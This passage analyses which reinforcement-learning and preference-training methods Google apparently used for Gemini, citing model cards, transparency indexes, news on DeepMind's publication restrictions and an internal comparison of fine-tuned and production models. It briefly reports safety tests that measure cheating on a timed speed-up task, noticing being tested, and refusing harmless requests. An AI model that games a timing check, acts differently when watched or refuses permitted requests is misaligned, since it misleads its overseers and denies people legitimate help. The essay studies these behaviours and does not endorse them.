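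Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists "novel reinforcement learning techniques" as part of that model's training. Google described Gemma 1.1's training in almost the same words in 2024, and the method, unnamed at the time, was J-BOND. The phrase does not identify which techniques Deep Think used.

Google (2026) has also published a summary of the content used to train Gemini. It describes the post-training data as "different types of instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data, and human-preference data". Google uses the same sentence for Gemma 4, whose recipe was similar to Gemma 3's. The sentence is therefore compatible with BOND, WARM and WARP, but also with almost any other recipe.

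Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, and its section on model training takes up no more than two. Most of the report assesses risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

In April 2025, Fortune reported that an AI governance expert had called the safety evaluation information in the six-page Gemini 2.5 Pro model card "meager". Google replied that a fuller technical report would follow with the final version of the models. The Gemini 2.5 report, which describes RL\*F, appeared that summer.

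Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on openness, rates Google's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed". Google had introduced its list of methods with "for example", which leaves open whether the list is complete. The index's criteria include whether people annotated new data and whether models generated it, which in preference training is the difference between RLHF and RLAIF.

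### Indirect evidence

Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1, but that does not show whether it also used the method for a Gemini model. Google describes Gemma as built from the research and technology behind Gemini, which supports inferring Gemma's methods from Gemini's but not the reverse. Google could also choose a method for a small open model that it would not use on a much larger one, where sampling three responses per prompt takes far more compute.

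Experiments on Gemini models are slightly more suggestive. SCoRe and GenRM both include them, and SCoRe appeared in September 2024, three months before Google's first experimental reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. According to the Gemini 2.5 report, reinforcement learning taught the thinking models to use more computation before answering. That description fits many methods, and it does not mention SCoRe's two attempts or its bonus for improving on the first.

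Google describes a reinforcement learning stage for both Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 2.5. SLiC-HF, DPO and IPO replace that stage, so they are unlikely to have been the main algorithm for either, though Google could have used one of them at some other point in training.

Google's descriptions of the disclosed stages are general enough to cover WARM, WARP and BOND. An averaged reward model is still a reward model, and a moving anchor is one of many changes that could make long training runs more stable. The phrase "model-based generative rewards" comes closest to describing GenRM's written checks, but it might equally refer to the Critic.

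A statement about Gemini like the one in the BOND paper about Gemma 1.1 would settle the matter, but the most informative comparable statement concerns the preference stage as a whole. In June 2026, researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, using Gemini's own data. They compared the resulting models with the production models, which had also been through the later stages, including reinforcement learning.

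As they report in Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the two kinds of model scored much the same on every set of tests:

- choices in simulated moral dilemmas, and whether the model noticed that it was in a test
- refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and unsafe answers to harmful ones
- cheating when asked to speed up a program that a timing script measures
- a range of behaviors in answers to 50,000 anonymized user prompts

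The researchers had not expected this result, and they cautioned that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. It suggests that the choice of preference algorithm made little difference to the safety of these two models. Sharma and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about answer quality.

The comparison does not rule out an effect from AI feedback. In Gemini 1.0 and 2.5, a model helped revise the safety examples used for supervised fine-tuning, so a model's judgements could shape Gemini's behavior before reinforcement learning began. The tests measured safety and cheating, not how helpful or well written the answers were. Preference training may still account for much of the difference in those qualities, as it did for Gemini 1.0's answers about images.

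### Rules on publishing research

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new policies included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. Three former researchers told the newspaper that the group was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*.

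Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the same investigation and its mostly unnamed sources. Statements from Google DeepMind's own staff are consistent with it. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that the company's AGI safety team now concentrates more on getting its work into production. The team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, but it now works closely with the Gemini teams on aligning present models. They add that most of the team's work on safeguards against severe risks is unpublished. That work is separate from preference training, but it shows that Google can use a method without publishing a paper on it.

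The less often Google names the methods it uses, the weaker its silence about a method is as evidence that it didn't use that method. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that Google used a given published method to train Gemini. If Google named 80% of the methods it used, its silence would lower that probability to 17%. If it named 10%, silence would lower it only to 47%. These percentages are invented, but Google's practice with Gemini looks much closer to the second case, since it must have used some reinforcement learning algorithm and names none.

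Under the reported rules, a published method might also be less likely to be one that Google relies on, because the methods that gave Gemini an advantage would be the hardest to publish. This applies only weakly to the methods from 2023 and 2024, which appeared before the Financial Times report. Google certainly used some of those after publishing them. The Gemma 3 report came out between eight and fourteen months after the papers on WARM, WARP and BOND.
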